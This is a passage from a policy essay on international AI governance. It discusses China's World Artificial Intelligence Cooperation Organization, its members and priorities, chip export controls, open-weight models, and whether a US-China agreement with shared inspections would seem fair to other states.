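China offers excluded states an alternative. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. By November 2026 the number had risen to 38, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. China was the first to ratify, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports, and Russia's government accepted the agreement the same month.

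WAICO's members include states in several of the positions described above. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, including the middle powers Brazil and Indonesia; Malaysia, which hosts data centres for foreign companies; and Russia, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, which are under American sanctions. It does not list India, the Emirates or any of the G7 countries.

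WAICO has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as training and technology for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the United Nations. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists common technical standards, systems that work together and support for open-source software. Neither account mentions any duty to report computing power, disclose the pace of research or admit inspectors.

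WAICO's openness consists mostly of sharing finished products. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to set the rules would have little appeal without its strong open-weight models. China has also outlined plans for about 5,000 training places through forums such as the African Union and BRICS. The models and training places address the fear of exclusion more directly than a pace index would, but they reveal nothing about unreleased Chinese models.

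WAICO's Council can set up working groups, and one might in future collect declarations of chips or reports of accidents. Russia and Iran might give a body in Shanghai information that they would not give American inspectors. Blablová cautions that little is known about how the organisation will work or who will fund it, and thinks it mostly combines activities China already ran with individual countries. In the same collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objects that China promotes state control of information in the name of sovereignty. An organisation that puts sovereignty first may also be reluctant to inspect its members.

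China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO shortly before the Shenzhen summit, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The same report describes WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips. If host states had to choose between two such groups, customers could move to whichever group required less disclosure.

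### What could weaken the controls

Conditions on chip sales will matter less as more countries make chips. Suppose the world produces 10 million AI chips a year and the states in an agreement control 95 percent of those chips. The remaining 500,000 would be enough to supply 25 projects with 20,000 chips each. Restrictions also encourage excluded states to build their own factories. An agreement that included China would cover Chinese factories as well as those that supply Nvidia, so it would be far harder to evade than American controls alone.

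Open models reduce the cost of entry even if chips remain scarce. According to Chatham House, the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights would take up about 5.6 terabytes and just fit in the memory of 70 H100s, costing about $2 million. A country that could never afford to train such a model could still run it. This would give its researchers a strong starting point, though it would not put the country at the frontier. The advantage will grow if AI systems become able to do more of the research.

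The supply of open models may not last. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose the release of weights once open models become dangerous enough. China may already be moving to restrict releases. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' weights. Such limits would slow outsiders, but they would also confirm the fear that the leading states will keep the best AI for themselves.

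### Whether two powers can make the rules

Many governments would object to rules that Washington and Beijing wrote alone. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, whose members include China, Russia, India and Iran, declared in September 2025 that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report from Chinese state media, quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". It also quotes Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who thought WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI.

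Governments have a diplomatic interest in saying such things at a Chinese summit, but a developing country could resent a permanent limit on its own technology whatever it thinks of China. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China had been gaining ground in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI skills, while it "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". The wording suggests that the diplomat does not fully endorse China's claim, though the help is evidently welcome.

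Inspectors, customs officers and cloud companies need cooperation from the countries where they work, and a government that considers the rules unfair may enforce them slowly or ignore smugglers. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory because it let five states keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else. An AI agreement that let only the United States and China keep frontier developers would invite the same complaint.

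Negotiating with every state first could take years, during which the two main developers, the United States and China, would go on racing. They could instead begin with an agreement between themselves and let other countries help check it. There is a precedent in the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons complained that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage, and in 1967 President Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same international inspectors. If Brazilian or Indian inspectors could see for themselves at American and Chinese data centres whether the two countries had slowed down, their own governments would find it harder to refuse inspections at home.
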